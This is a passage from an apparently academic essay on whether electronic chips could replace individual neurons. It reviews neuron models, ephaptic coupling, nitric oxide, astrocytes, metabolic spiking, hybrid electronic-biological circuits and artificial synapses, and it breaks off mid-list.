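NMDA receptors still matter. When Ujfalussy and colleagues removed the voltage-sensitive channels, each excitatory input had a smaller and briefer effect. During steady, lifelike input, the receptors mostly changed how large each input's contribution to the sum was and how long it lasted. A chip could reproduce much of this by adding the contributions, provided its designer had measured them while the cell was active rather than at rest.

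The two groups' results are closer than they seem. Beniaguev and colleagues' seven-layer network explained 94.6 percent of the variance in one cell's voltage, and Ujfalussy and colleagues' nearly linear model explained about 90 percent in another's. But Ujfalussy and colleagues removed the cell's ability to spike before they measured its voltage, whereas Beniaguev and colleagues wanted to predict spikes, and a small error in voltage can shift or prevent a spike. If the voltage has a standard deviation of 4 mV, a model that explains 90 percent of its variance is typically wrong by about 1.3 mV, enough to move a spike by about 2.5 ms if the voltage is rising by 0.5 mV per millisecond. Ujfalussy and colleagues also found that extra dendritic units helped most with the large rises in voltage that lead to spikes.

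The good scores for simple models of real cells are consistent with the poor score for the integrate-and-fire model of a simulated cell, because the tasks differed. In the experiments with real cells, the model received the same single current that an electrode delivered to the cell. In the simulation, the model had to combine 1,278 inputs, and the dendrites made this difficult. The scores also use different scales, so 0.83 for a real cell isn't a worse result than 0.99 for a simulated one. A real cell's response to the same input varies from trial to trial, while the simulation's doesn't. The simulation also contains only what its programmers put in, so even a perfect copy of it would reproduce its mistakes.

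### A fly's brain built from simple units

A large network of units that are each only roughly right might go badly wrong, or the errors might hardly matter. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built such a network from a wiring map of a fruit fly's central brain, based on electron microscope images. They represented each of the brain's 127,400 neurons by an integrate-and-fire unit. The number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of their connection, and the predicted transmitter determined whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. They took the other values from earlier work, except for the size of the voltage change that a single synapse causes.

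They then made the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire in the model and watched a motor neuron called MN9, which lifts part of the proboscis when the fly feeds. With the sugar neurons firing at 100 spikes a second, MN9 responded every time. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it responded in only one of 100 runs. The sugar neurons on one side drove the MN9 on the opposite side more strongly, which fits the way a real fly bends its proboscis towards food.

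For a broader test, the researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and ten of them did. Four of the other 95 types also did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent, but answering no every time would have scored 87 percent. A more informative result is that the model correctly predicted ten of the 14 types that worked, with one false alarm. When the researchers ran the model with each type firing at 200 spikes a second instead of 50, it produced five more false alarms.

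The model's errors have identifiable causes. Activating Phantom neurons makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but not the model fly. Phantom appears to inhibit a second inhibitory neuron, allowing the cells which that neuron suppresses to fire. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so removing inhibition has no effect. Another type of neuron, Usnea, matters a great deal to feeding in real flies but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that it signals with neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that the model leaves out. When they reduced an enzyme that Usnea would need to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

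The model predicts well which neurons drive which others, and the shuffling test shows that this depends on the wiring. Shiu and colleagues don't expect its firing rates to be accurate, and they counted any firing as a response. Their results suggest that a circuit can work with crude model neurons for some purposes, but don't show that an integrate-and-fire chip could replace a single fly neuron, because the neuron's neighbours would receive spikes at the wrong rate.

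### What a good fit shows

A good fit shows that a model and a neuron respond alike to the inputs tested, over the length of the test and on the chosen measure. The match may not hold beyond those conditions, and Ujfalussy and colleagues give an example of how it can fail. They compared simulated cells that differed only in the strength of their NMDA receptors relative to their AMPA receptors. When they activated up to 40 synapses one after another, one cell responded with more than the sum of its inputs, another with roughly the sum and a third with less. But under lifelike input, the cells behaved almost identically.

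The reverse happened with two cells that differed in whether their NMDA receptors responded less after repeated use. They behaved identically in the simple test but very differently under lifelike input, which often activated the same synapse more than once. An engineer who relied on the simple test would have rejected a good replacement in the first case and accepted a bad one in the second.

Beniaguev and colleagues' published abstract reports that their network also did well with inputs far outside the range it was trained on. That is better evidence than a high score on familiar input, but the target was still one simulated cell. Testing a particular ability directly can also help, since an average score may hide a failure on rare events. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* describes such a test, in which a fitted network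 had to reproduce the extra response that NMDA receptors give to two inputs close together in time.

*What Is the Most Realistic Single-Compartment Model of Spike Initiation?* (Brette, 2015) distinguishes between what a model makes predictions about and whether those predictions are correct. A fitted network can predict spikes very accurately but make no prediction about, for example, the effect of a drug that blocks potassium channels, because it has no potassium channels. A simulation with channels makes a prediction about the drug's effect, even if it predicts spikes less accurately. A replacement neuron would need to respond correctly to such a drug only if the person who has it might take one.

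A more serious gap is that the fitted model doesn't learn as a neuron does. Spieler and colleagues trained their model on half-second samples and showed it following the simulated cell for two seconds. A neuron's rule for turning inputs into spikes changes as its synapses change, but the fitted model's rule is fixed. The model's parameters don't correspond to particular channels or molecules, so there is no obvious way to apply a neuron's own learning to them. Spieler and colleagues adjusted these parameters with a standard machine-learning method that they don't consider biologically plausible, and they warn against using their model to draw conclusions about how real neurons learn. Fitting a model to spikes alone doesn't show how a chip should change its parameters over time.

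## Signals that do not pass through synapses

A model fitted to synaptic inputs and spikes leaves out anything else that affects when a neuron fires. Neurons sit in salty fluid that conducts electricity, among drifting chemicals and glial cells, and each has its own energy supply. A replacement chip needs a substitute for one of these influences if removing or altering that influence changes other neurons' spikes by more than their ordinary variability. The chip needs faster parts to reproduce an influence that changes within a millisecond than one that changes over hours.

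### Electric fields

When ions flow into a neuron at one place and out at another, the current completes its circuit through the fluid outside. The fluid has some resistance, so the voltage in it varies slightly from place to place. A neuron's channels respond to the difference between the voltage just inside the membrane, Vᵢ, and the voltage just outside it, Vₑ:

Vₘ = Vᵢ − Vₑ

If a neighbour's spike lowers Vₑ by 0.2 mV and Vᵢ stays the same, the membrane voltage Vₘ rises by 0.2 mV and the cell comes slightly closer to firing. Physiologists call this ephaptic coupling.

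Jæger and Tveito (2026), in *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons*, simulated two pyramidal cells whose axons passed within 1 µm of each other. A spike in one cell lowered the voltage in the surrounding fluid by about 0.5 mV at its own axon and 0.2 mV at its neighbour's. This didn't make the neighbour fire, even when a steady current had brought it close to threshold. It fired only when the fluid's conductivity was a fiftieth of its normal value. But rapid firing in one cell changed the interval between the other's spikes by several milliseconds.

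They also simulated two Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellum, which fire without any input. Their spikes started 5 ms apart and synchronized after about 8 seconds. At about 32 spikes a second, each spike shifted the timing by only 0.02 ms on average. The simulation had no noise. In real cells, noise might undo such small shifts before they added up.

Anastassiou, Perin and colleagues (2011), in *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons*, measured the effect in slices of cortex from young rats. They blocked the synapses with drugs and placed up to twelve fine electrodes in and around the cells. One electrode passed a weak alternating current to imitate the fields in a living brain, which typically change the outside voltage by less than 0.5 mV. The membrane voltage also changed by less than 0.5 mV, and in one set of recordings by about 0.16 mV. The threshold was around 25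 mV above rest, so a change this small could not make a resting neuron fire.

They then made 25 cells fire two to four times a second by injecting a steady current. The field changed the timing of the spikes but not their number. They scored the timing on a scale from 0, where spikes have no preferred point in the field's cycle, to 1, where every spike falls at the same point. For a field of one cycle per second, the score rose from 0.046 at the weakest setting to 0.145 at the strongest. If the preference varies smoothly over the cycle, a score of 0.145 means that a spike is about 1.8 times as likely at the best moment as at the worst. At 30 cycles per second, only the strongest field had a clear effect. When they recorded from four neighbouring cells at once, a slow field shifted all four towards firing at the same point in its cycle.

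Like noise, a field shifts spikes most when the voltage is rising slowly. A 0.5 mV shift moves a spike by 5 ms if the voltage is rising at 0.1 mV per millisecond, but by only 0.1 ms if it is rising at 5 mV per millisecond. Input in a living brain fluctuates, so single neurons there probably respond less to a field than those in the slices did. The 0.5 mV shift is also much smaller than the random swings of 2.2 to 4.5 mV that London and colleagues calculated for living cortex.

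However, a field can reach thousands of neurons at once. If 1,000 cells each have independent noise of 2.2 mV, averaging across them reduces the noise to about 0.07 mV, so a shared shift of 0.2 mV is nearly three times as large. *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex* (2021) provides evidence that the tissue's own fields can affect groups of cells. The experimenters cut a slice of cortex in two, and the rhythm of activity in one half still influenced the rhythm in the other. The effect disappeared when they rotated one half so that its layers no longer lined up with the other's. Slices can mislead, though, because neurons in them are much more likely to produce rhythms that rarely occur in living animals, as Cao notes in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*.

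*In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation* (2023) makes a bolder claim. It argues that electric fields guide neurons in two areas of the frontal cortex into networks that store a memory. It relies on fields calculated from recordings made during a memory task. The removal test would require altering the fields and seeing whether the neurons' activity changed.

The best evidence comes from the cerebellum, where Purkinje cells lie close together. In *Ephaptic Coupling Promotes Synchronous Firing of Cerebellar Purkinje Cells* (2018), Han, Guo and colleagues found that one cell's electric field is strong enough to open sodium channels in nearby axons. They also found that in awake mice, a surprisingly large share of neighbouring cells fired within a millisecond of each other, and that this synchrony needed neither chemical nor electrical synapses. *Coordination of spike timing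 among the neurons of the cerebellum* (2026) reports a similar pattern during rapid eye movements. As the cells fired faster, spikes less than 1 ms apart became disproportionately common, but spikes 2 to 4 ms apart did not. Gap junctions may have contributed to this pattern along with fields.

Electric fields can also inhibit Purkinje cells. Neighbouring neurons called basket cells wrap their fibres around the start of a Purkinje cell's axon, forming a structure called a pinceau. *Basket to Purkinje Cell Inhibitory Ephaptic Coupling Is Abolished in Episodic Ataxia* (2023) describes experiments in which researchers blocked the chemical synapses with a drug and then stimulated basket cells with light. Firing still fell briefly by about 15 percent in Purkinje cells with a pinceau from the stimulated cells, but not in those without one. The effect was absent in animals with a form of episodic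 ataxia, an inherited movement disorder. Norton, Lackey and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Structural and functional evidence for ephaptic control of Purkinje cell spike timing* that about 50 basket cells contribute to each pinceau, and that by firing together they can control the precise timing of a Purkinje cell's spikes in a living animal.

A chip could sense the field with an electrode placed where the axon used to begin, and add the reading to its calculated voltage. Producing the field is harder. One cortical neuron contributes so little to the shared field that surgeons could probably ignore its contribution, but they could not ignore that of a million neurons. A replacement for a Purkinje or basket cell would have to drive a real current through the fluid, timed to within a fraction of a millisecond. Fields therefore pass the test for some single cells in the cerebellum, but in the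 cortex the evidence supports only a modest effect on timing, most likely to matter across large groups of cells.

### Chemicals that spread through tissue

Nitric oxide is a gas that neurons make on demand. The enzyme that makes it sits beside NMDA receptors and responds to the calcium they let in (*Listening in Reverse*, 2026). The gas has a diffusion coefficient of about 3,000 square micrometres per second, so a typical molecule would drift 10 µm in about 6 ms and 100 µm in about half a second if nothing destroyed it first. It acts on the cells it reaches either by attaching to proteins directly or by activating an enzyme that produces another messenger. Both routes can alter ion channels. Because the gas needs no synapse, it can affect even inactive neurons, according to *Nitric Oxide Signaling in the Auditory Pathway* (2021).

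Steinert, Robinson and colleagues (2011), in *Nitric Oxide Is an Activity-Dependent Regulator of Target Neuron Intrinsic Excitability*, studied neurons from the auditory brainstem and the hippocampus. Activity at excitatory synapses released nitric oxide, which more than tripled the current through Kv2 potassium channels. These channels then took over from Kv3 channels in ending each spike. The spikes changed shape only modestly, but the cells combined their inputs very differently, so an engineer who compared only spike shapes could miss the change.

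The integrate-and-fire equation shows how a change in channels can affect firing. Suppose a chemical makes the membrane leakier, reducing both its resistance and its time constant by a quarter. A current that previously gave an R I of 30 mV and 46 spikes a second would now produce only about 30 spikes a second. A chip that did not model the chemical's effect would keep firing at the old rate. This error would recur with every spike, so averaging over time would not remove it.

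*Nitric Oxide Orchestrates a Power-Law Modulation of Sympathetic Firing Behaviors* (2018) describes experiments on spinal cords from newborn rats that raised nitric oxide by supplying arginine, its raw material, or lowered it by blocking the enzyme that makes it. Both treatments changed firing, but not in one consistent direction. The gas can increase transmitter release at one place and weaken a cell's response to transmitter at another, so a designer can't apply a single rule to every neuron.

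Other chemicals spread in a similar way. *Investigations into Potential Extrasynaptic Communication between the Dopaminergic and Nitrergic Systems* (2012) reviews evidence that neurons release dopamine both at synapses and away from them. Dopamine is a neuromodulator, a chemical that changes how neurons respond to their other inputs.

A chip could measure such a chemical and adjust its time constant or threshold to match. Changes in excitability often last for minutes, so the sensor could be slow by electronic standards, but it would need to be sensitive. Garthwaite (2008), in *Concepts of neural nitric oxide-mediated transmission*, reports that nitric oxide's receptors greatly amplify even brief, weak signals. The chip would also have to produce nitric oxide when the original neuron would have. The experiments support including nitric oxide in replacements for neurons that make it or respond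 to it, but researchers have to measure the effect separately for each type of cell.

### Astrocytes

Astrocytes keep neurons alive and regulate the potassium and transmitter around them. They also respond to transmitters with a rise in calcium and can release signalling chemicals of their own. Their thin branches touch up to 90 percent of synapses in the mouse cortex, according to *Astrocytes, Noradrenaline, α1-Adrenoreceptors, and Neuromodulation* (2021).

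The strongest recent evidence that these signals matter concerns norepinephrine (also called noradrenaline), a neuromodulator released when something in the surroundings demands attention. *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses* (Lefton, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that norepinephrine weakens certain synapses by acting on astrocytes. Deleting its receptors from astrocytes alone abolished the effect, as did three separate methods of silencing astrocytes. The effect did not depend on norepinephrine binding to neurons, which had been the obvious explanation.

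Norepinephrine raises calcium in astrocytes, which then release ATP. Adenosine formed from this ATP acts on the sending side of the synapse and reduces transmitter release. *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior* (2025) describes this route at synapses between two regions of the hippocampus. The calcium response alone usually takes seconds, far longer than a spike.

Lefton and colleagues' main result concerns the strength of synapses, so its effect on spikes has to be inferred, but a fairly small change in transmitter release could be enough to affect whether a cell fires. In the earlier example of 80 neurons firing at once onto one cell, if adenosine raised the failure rate from 50 to 55 percent, the cell's chance of firing would fall from about 54 percent to about 22 percent.

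Cao also cites work in fruit flies showing that astrocytes directly control startle responses and movement guided by chemicals. The evidence that glutamate from astrocytes synchronizes neurons comes from slices of hippocampus, and she calls it only suggestive.

If surgeons replaced a neuron with a chip but left the astrocytes in place, the chip would need adenosine sensors where it releases transmitter, so that it could release less when the astrocytes signalled. It would also have to supply the chemicals that the astrocytes normally detect from that neuron. It wouldn't need the lactate that astrocytes provide to help fuel neurons. There is strong evidence that some synapses can't respond normally to norepinephrine without astrocytes, but it doesn't establish that every synapse needs moment-to-moment signals from an astrocyte.

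### Spikes that may protect the cell

A neuron uses ATP to pump ions back after a spike. This turns ATP into ADP, which mitochondria recycle into ATP. *Metabolically regulated spiking could serve neuronal energy homeostasis* (Chintaluri and Vogels, 2023) proposes that a neuron sometimes fires because it has too much ATP. When the neuron is quiet, little ADP returns to the mitochondria and ATP production stalls. Electrons then escape and form reactive oxygen species, molecules that can damage the cell. A spike uses ATP and restarts production. Very heavy demand for ATP also produces these molecules, so a neuron under such demand would benefit from firing less.

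Their model combines the two dangers in one signal:

M = ROS × (ATP − ATP₀)

ROS is the level of reactive oxygen species, which are harmful molecules, and ATP₀ is the ATP level at which the model produces the least of them. M is high when the cell has surplus ATP and a high ROS level, and negative when ATP runs short. The model neuron fires without input when M is above one threshold, and can't fire even with input when M is below a second, lower threshold.

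Chintaluri and Vogels then built a network of 10,000 integrate-and-fire neurons with a current controlled by this kind of signal. When they switched off the outside input, activity collapsed. The metabolic current then pushed a few neurons over the threshold, and their spikes set off others, producing bursts of activity that continued without the input. Metabolic spikes affect other neurons in this model, but the researchers programmed the mechanism into it.

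The general proposal rests on modelling and indirect evidence. Chintaluri and Vogels say that nobody has observed in neurons the rise in reactive oxygen species that follows low energy use in other cells. The closest experiments involve neurons that help control sleep in fruit flies. Sleep loss raises reactive oxygen species in these neurons, which alters a potassium channel and makes the neurons fire faster. The experimenters could increase these molecules with a light-activated protein or reduce them by giving electrons an alternative path. The natural change takes several hours. These experiments support a causal link between metabolism and firing in one type of cell, but they don't show that neurons in general fire to protect themselves.

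Chintaluri and Vogels suggest keeping Purkinje cells silent with an electric current to see whether ATP and reactive oxygen species rise and the cells die sooner. If they don't, the protective explanation is doubtful, at least for those cells.

A chip has no mitochondria to protect, but if the proposal is right, the neuron's neighbours would normally receive its metabolic spikes, and the chip would need to estimate the neuron's energy use to reproduce them. It could do much of this from the inputs and spikes it already records, though it would miss changes in the supply of sugar or oxygen. A designer who treated these spikes as ordinary noise might get their average number right but miss that they become more common after a quiet period. A model fitted to a few seconds of recordings would also miss a change that takes hours. There is not yet enough evidence to require metabolic spiking in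 every chip, but it is worth testing for before designing a replacement.

### Adding inputs and outputs

A functionalist can accept all of these findings and extend the description of what a neuron does. Besides synaptic signals, the neuron's inputs would include the voltage outside the cell and the concentrations of nitric oxide and adenosine. Its outputs would also include the currents and chemicals it produces, and its energy use would be one of its internal states. Mitchell Porter gave this kind of reply to Parra.

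The counter-reply is that a device able to sense and emit all these things would be close to a cell. Cao makes the related point that if a mental state depends on a very detailed functional description, functionalism moves towards the view that only biological systems can have that state. Calling a description "functional" would then rule out much less than it seems to, since "neuron" can itself be a functional description, as the philosopher William Lycan observed.

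This is a serious difficulty for anyone who expects a simple chip to work. But the device would resemble a cell mostly at its surface, where it meets living tissue. An electrode and a chemical sensor can feed numbers to a digital processor, and none of the four influences requires the processor itself to contain ions or mitochondria. Not every physical process in a neuron belongs on the list. For example, Parra mentions the extremely faint light that neurons emit. Under the test used here, a designer would have to copy it only if altering it changed other cells' behavior by more than that behavior normally varies.

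A brain made entirely of chips would have to calculate the spread of nitric oxide instead of sensing it. Suppose a computer divides a 1.2-litre brain into cubes 10 µm wide. With the diffusion coefficient used earlier, a standard method must update each of the 1.2 trillion or so cubes about 180 times a second. That makes roughly 200 trillion updates a second for one chemical, which is within reach of existing supercomputers. Cubes 1 µm wide would require 100,000 times as many updates, because there would be 1,000 times as many cubes and each would need updating 100 times as often. The computation needed to replace the real chemistry therefore depends heavily on how local its effects are.

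## What has happened when circuits took the place of real neurons

Since the early 1990s, researchers have built electronic neurons and connected some of them to living tissue, mostly lobster nerve cells and slices of rodent brain. No one has yet taken a working neuron out of a brain and left a chip doing its job, as the surgeons do in Chalmers's story. In the closest experiments, a circuit connected to a handful of living neurons helped them produce their normal rhythm. Other devices ran beside a neuron for comparison or replaced one side of a synapse.

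### Chips compared with cells

Mahowald and Douglas (1991), in *A silicon neuron*, described an analog chip that imitates the ion currents behind a spike. The design relied on a similarity between the physics of conduction in silicon devices and in cell membranes. The chip ran in real time and used little power. Recordings reproduced by Brinz (2026), in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, show the chip and a neuron from the cortex responding to injected current with similar trains of spikes, though the chip's voltages were about ten times as large. The comparison did not show how the chip would affect another cell.

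Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal solid state neurons*, tried to match particular cells. Their design is also analog. It uses pairs of transistors that pass a current I along an S-shaped curve as the voltage V rises:

I = ½ I_max [1 + tanh β(V − V_t)]

The current is half its maximum at V_t, and β sets how steep the curve is. The fraction of open channels in a membrane follows a similar curve, but its steepness varies between channel types. The designers therefore added the currents of several transistor pairs with different settings, and needed nine pairs to reproduce one potassium channel.

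Researchers recorded from two types of neuron in slices of rat brain, one from the hippocampus and the other from the part of the brainstem that controls breathing. They injected a varying current into the cell body through an electrode. A program then adjusted the equations for the chip's transistor circuit until the calculated voltage followed the recording for just under a second. The fitted equations also had to predict the cell's response to other currents. Because these equations describe the circuit itself, an engineer can enter the fitted values directly as chip settings.

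Abu-Hassan and colleagues report 94 to 97 percent agreement between their circuits' voltage and the cells' voltage over 60 different currents. Agreement on spikes was much lower. In the examples they show, the coincidence factor, also used in the spike-prediction work described earlier, was 29 and 43 percent for the hippocampal cell and 71 and 56 percent for the brainstem cell.

The two scores differ so much because a neuron spends little of its time spiking. The voltage score is 100 percent minus the typical error as a share of the full voltage range, which was about 145 mV in the cell. Suppose a cell fires ten times a second, and each spike is a 100 mV pulse lasting 1 ms. A model that never fired but otherwise matched the cell's voltage would have a typical error of 10 mV and score 93 percent. A high score for voltage is therefore weak evidence that a chip could replace the cell, since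 the cell's neighbours respond mainly to its spikes. The cell's own variability also lowers the spike score, but its effect would have to be large to account for a score as low as 29 percent.

Abu-Hassan and colleagues tested a simpler chip, with three kinds of channel, and found that it agreed very well with its own equations. But their predictions for living cells came from calculations with the larger set of equations rather than from a chip. Drugs blocked the cells' synapses during the recordings. The model also has no active dendrites, which the researchers say a fuller version would need. They don't report connecting a chip to tissue.

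They chose analog hardware partly to save power, which matters in an implant. The brainstem version used 139 billionths of a watt while firing 240 times a second. They put the digital equivalent at a billion times as much, or 139 watts. A whole desktop computer might use that much, so we can probably learn little from the comparison about a digital chip designed for the purpose.

### An electronic neuron in a lobster's stomach circuit

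The stomatogastric ganglion is a small cluster of neurons that controls a lobster's stomach muscles. About 14 of them form the pyloric circuit, which keeps up a three-part rhythm even in a dish. In the talk *Small Networks of Biological and Electronic Neurons*, Abarbanel (2000) reported that the individual neurons behave chaotically but together produce a regular rhythm. He also estimated that three to five variables are enough to describe each one, which makes them much easier to imitate than a cortical neuron with thousands of synapses.

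Pinto, Varona and colleagues (2000), in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, describe simple analog circuits of this sort, which solve four equations. In the same year, Szücs and colleagues connected an electronic neuron to living pyloric neurons. According to Aliaga et al. (2003), it followed the Hindmarsh-Rose equations, whose usual form is

dx/dt = y + 3x² − x³ − z + I

dy/dt = 1 − 5x² − y

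dz/dt = r[s(x − x₀) − z]

Here x is the voltage and I is the input current. The variable y changes quickly and ends each spike. Because r is small, z changes slowly. It builds up over several spikes until the neuron stops firing, then falls until the next burst can begin. The constants s and x₀ set how strongly z responds to the voltage. Nothing in the equations corresponds to a particular ion channel.

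Szücs and colleagues connected the electronic neuron to the living ones through an adjustable artificial synapse, which passed a current proportional to the difference between the two voltages, much as a gap junction does. They could also reverse the current's sign, so that the two neurons pushed each other's voltages apart. When they isolated pyloric neurons and the normal rhythm broke down, adding the electronic neuron restored it, whether the electronic neuron's own activity was regular or irregular.

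Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to replacing a neuron, because living cells that had lost their rhythm regained it when connected to an electronic neuron. But success meant restoring the rhythm, which is a looser standard than matching individual spikes. The electronic neuron exchanged only electrical current with the tissue. It released no transmitter and had no receptors for the neuromodulators that adjust the circuit in a living lobster.

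Denker, Szucs and colleagues (2005), in *A network of electronic neural oscillators*, compared three connected electronic neurons with the living lobster circuit while driving each network with a regular outside signal. The electronic network reproduced the behaviour of the cells that set the pyloric rhythm. Matching the response to a signal is a harder test than matching the undisturbed rhythm, because two circuits with the same undisturbed rhythm can respond differently when driven. But the electronic network wasn't connected to the lobster's, so the test couldn't reveal problems that might arise from joining them.

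A technique called the dynamic clamp can also connect digital neurons to living ones. One electrode measures a living cell's voltage. A computer calculates the current that a synapse from the model neuron would deliver at that voltage, and a second electrode injects it. This cycle repeats thousands of times a second, so the cell receives a nearly continuous current.

In *Coupling a model neuron to a rhythmic biological circuit*, Prinz and Marder used the dynamic clamp to add a model neuron to the lobster's circuit. The model neuron fired steadily on its own, but it fired in bursts when they connected it to a living neuron so that each inhibited the other. With suitable settings, the model neuron slowed the whole rhythm, but over the following hours the living part of the circuit sped up.

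Because living tissue responds slowly to a replacement, a short test may be misleading. The tissue may gradually compensate for a chip that is slightly wrong, in which case the test would make the chip look worse than it is. Or the tissue may keep changing while the chip stays the same, so a chip that matches well in the first ten minutes could match poorly by the next day.

In *Real-time interaction between a neuromorphic electronic circuit and the spinal cord*, Jung, Brauer and Abbas connected an isolated lamprey spinal cord to a larger circuit, an analog chip that imitates the cord's own circuits for movement. When signals passed in both directions, the combined system settled into stable, lasting oscillations. The cord was already oscillating, so the chip added to it rather than replacing part of it.

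### An adjustable part in a thalamic circuit

In mammals, signals from the eye reach the cortex through relay neurons in the thalamus. Nearby inhibitory neurons receive input from the relay neurons and inhibit them in return. In *Feedback inhibition controls spike transfer in hybrid thalamic circuits*, Le Masson and colleagues (2002) rebuilt this loop in a dish from living and artificial cells and fed it simulated retinal activity. *An FPGA-Based Silicon Neuronal Network with Selectable Excitability Silicon Neurons* cites work by Le Masson's group as an example of a network joining silicon neurons to biological ones.

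The artificial part let the researchers set the strength of the inhibition, which is hard to control in an intact brain. When they raised it above a critical value, the circuit tended to oscillate and the relay neuron's spikes stopped following the retinal input. Relay neurons often fire a burst when inhibition ends, and the burst excites the inhibitory cells again, so strong feedback can keep the cycle going. Weaker feedback and noradrenaline, which acted on the living cell, each made the output follow the input more closely.

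The artificial cells exchanged signals with living ones well enough to form a working loop. But Le Masson and colleagues were studying how the thalamus controls what reaches the cortex, so they measured how well the relay neuron's spikes followed the input. That measurement doesn't establish that the artificial cells would behave just as the originals did.

### How much working circuits can differ

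Some of these devices worked in place of real neurons even though all the devices differ from them in many details. One reason may be that a neural circuit can work with many different settings. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell pyloric circuit, with different combinations of cell properties and synaptic strengths. About 450,000 of them, or 2 percent, produced a rhythm within the range measured in real lobsters. Some of these circuits had very different settings but almost indistinguishable rhythms.

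A replacement neuron needs to be more than roughly right, because 98 percent of the versions failed and whether one setting works depends on the others. Suppose a circuit needs two synapses whose strengths add up to about 10. One lobster has strengths of 2 and 8, another has 8 and 2, and both circuits work. If a surgeon replaced the first lobster's first synapse with a copy of the second lobster's, the total would be 16 and the circuit would fail.

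The range of acceptable values for one part therefore depends on the circuit around it, and a replacement has to suit the individual who receives it. Abu-Hassan and colleagues found a similar trade-off inside single cells. They could estimate the channels' voltage thresholds and speeds quite well from their recordings, but not the maximum currents, because a change in one current could offset a change in another.

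The 2004 study compared the circuits' rhythms under one set of conditions. Circuits that produce the same rhythm under those conditions might respond differently to a neuromodulator or a change in temperature, so the designer of a lasting replacement has to test it under the conditions the animal will meet.

### Artificial synapses that respond to chemicals

The electronic neurons in these experiments communicated only by current. In *A biohybrid synapse with neurotransmitter-mediated plasticity*, Keene, Lubrano and colleagues (2020) built a device that responds to a neurotransmitter. Living, dopamine-releasing cells from the PC-12 line replaced the sending neuron, and a soft conducting polymer, on average about 100 nanometres away, replaced the receiving side.

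When the researchers applied a small voltage to the device, dopamine near its surface gave up electrons. This drew ions into or out of the polymer and changed its conductance. The electrons couldn't flow back, so the conductance still reflected the device's exposure to dopamine after the voltage was gone. Each of fifteen pulses changed the conductance by about 8.4 microsiemens. After four hours instead of two, more dopamine had built up and the change per pulse was 40 percent larger. Flowing fresh liquid over the device carried dopamine away, which imitated the way real cells take transmitter back up.

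The device is analog because its conductance can vary continuously. The conductance changes only when dopamine and a voltage pulse coincide, which resembles a rule by which some real synapses learn. But each pulse lasted two seconds, roughly a thousand times as long as a spike, and the device responded to a layer of cells rather than to one vesicle at a time. Keene and colleagues think smaller devices could detect single vesicles. The device replaces only part of the receiving side of a synapse. A replacement neuron would also have to send chemical signals to the next neuron, which they leave to the far future, perhaps with electronic pumps that release ions.

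*An organic brain-inspired platform with neurotransmitter closed-loop control, actuation and reinforcement learning* (2024) describes a polymer synapse that becomes stronger when exposed to dissolved dopamine and weaker when exposed to hydrogen peroxide. Dopamine's effect levels off at high concentrations. The apparatus digitizes the synapse's current and sends the result to a microcontroller, which drives a mechanical part. The apparatus is therefore analog where it meets the chemicals and digital further in, much like the chip in Chalmers's story.

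Another type of artificial synapse uses a memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it. *Organic Transistor‐Based Neuromorphic Electronics and Their Recent Applications*, a 2026 review, describes how Juzekaeva and colleagues used one to link two naturally unconnected neurons in slices of rat cortex. At first, a spike in one cell raised the other's voltage without making it fire. Repeated stimulation strengthened the connection by lowering the memristor's resistance, and once the resistance had fallen by about half, the second cell fired reliably. The memristor carried only electrical signals, so it couldn't reproduce the effects of transmitter on other receptors or on nearby astrocytes.

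Most electronic neurons also run at higher voltages than cells do. *Constructing artificial neurons with functional parameters comprehensively matching biological values* (Fu et al., 2025) describes an artificial neuron that uses memristors made with protein nanowires from bacteria to produce spikes of about 0.1 volts, close to a real neuron's. Chemical sensors let substances in the surrounding fluid change how the device fired, and it processed signals from living cells in real time. The similar voltages remove one obstacle to connecting chips and cells, because the two can work without amplifiers between them. This doesn't show that the device could replace a neuron in a circuit, since the living cells provided its input but did not depend on its output.

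Some of the newer work called "biohybrid" does not involve a nervous system. *Multifunctional Organic Materials, Devices, and Mechanisms for Neuroscience, Neuromorphic Computing, and Bioelectronics*, a 2025 review, describes devices tested on gels containing a transmitter, as a stand-in for the contact between brain and chip. *Nanoenabled Trainable Systems* describes a printed organic neuron that changed a Venus flytrap's response by injecting current. These tests help develop the materials, but they cannot show whether a neuron's neighbours would work normally with the device in its place.

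### Memory prostheses

People sometimes cite hippocampal prostheses as a case where a chip has replaced part of a brain. In rats, Berger and colleagues (2011) recorded spikes in one region of the hippocampus, used a mathematical model to predict which spikes should follow in the next region, and stimulated that region in the predicted pattern. The rats did better on a memory task, even when a drug had impaired the hippocampus. Hampson and colleagues (2018) used a similar method in patients who already had electrodes implanted to treat epilepsy, and their memory improved by about a third.

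These systems supplement the tissue they work with. The prosthesis calculates a pattern digitally, but it stimulates the patient's own neurons, which pass the signal on in the usual way. Each electrode also affects many cells at once. The drug experiment comes nearest to substitution, because the device made up for communication that the drug had disrupted. Even there, the measure was the animal's success at a task, which different firing patterns could produce.

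Unlike a lobster's ganglion or a slice of cortex, the patients could say what they experienced. But their reports don't bear on Chalmers's argument, because the patients had not lost the neurons whose replacement he imagines. None of the other experiments tested consciousness either. They measured voltages, rhythms and conductances over periods from a fraction of a second to several hours. The best of them show that a circuit can supply some of the electrical signals that living neurons need from one another.

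### Simulation and duplicate

The electronic neuron in the lobster's circuit and the memristor between two cortical cells are physical devices with real voltages, while the neuron in the dynamic clamp was a program. Brinz offers a way to describe this difference. He says a scientific model consists of a mathematical structure and statements of which measurable properties its variables stand for and which physical processes change those properties.

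A system simulates a target, relative to a model of it, if the system's measurable properties map onto the model's mathematical states. To duplicate the target, it must meet three conditions:

1. Its measurable properties have the same structure as the model's mathematical states.
2. They are the properties the model specifies.
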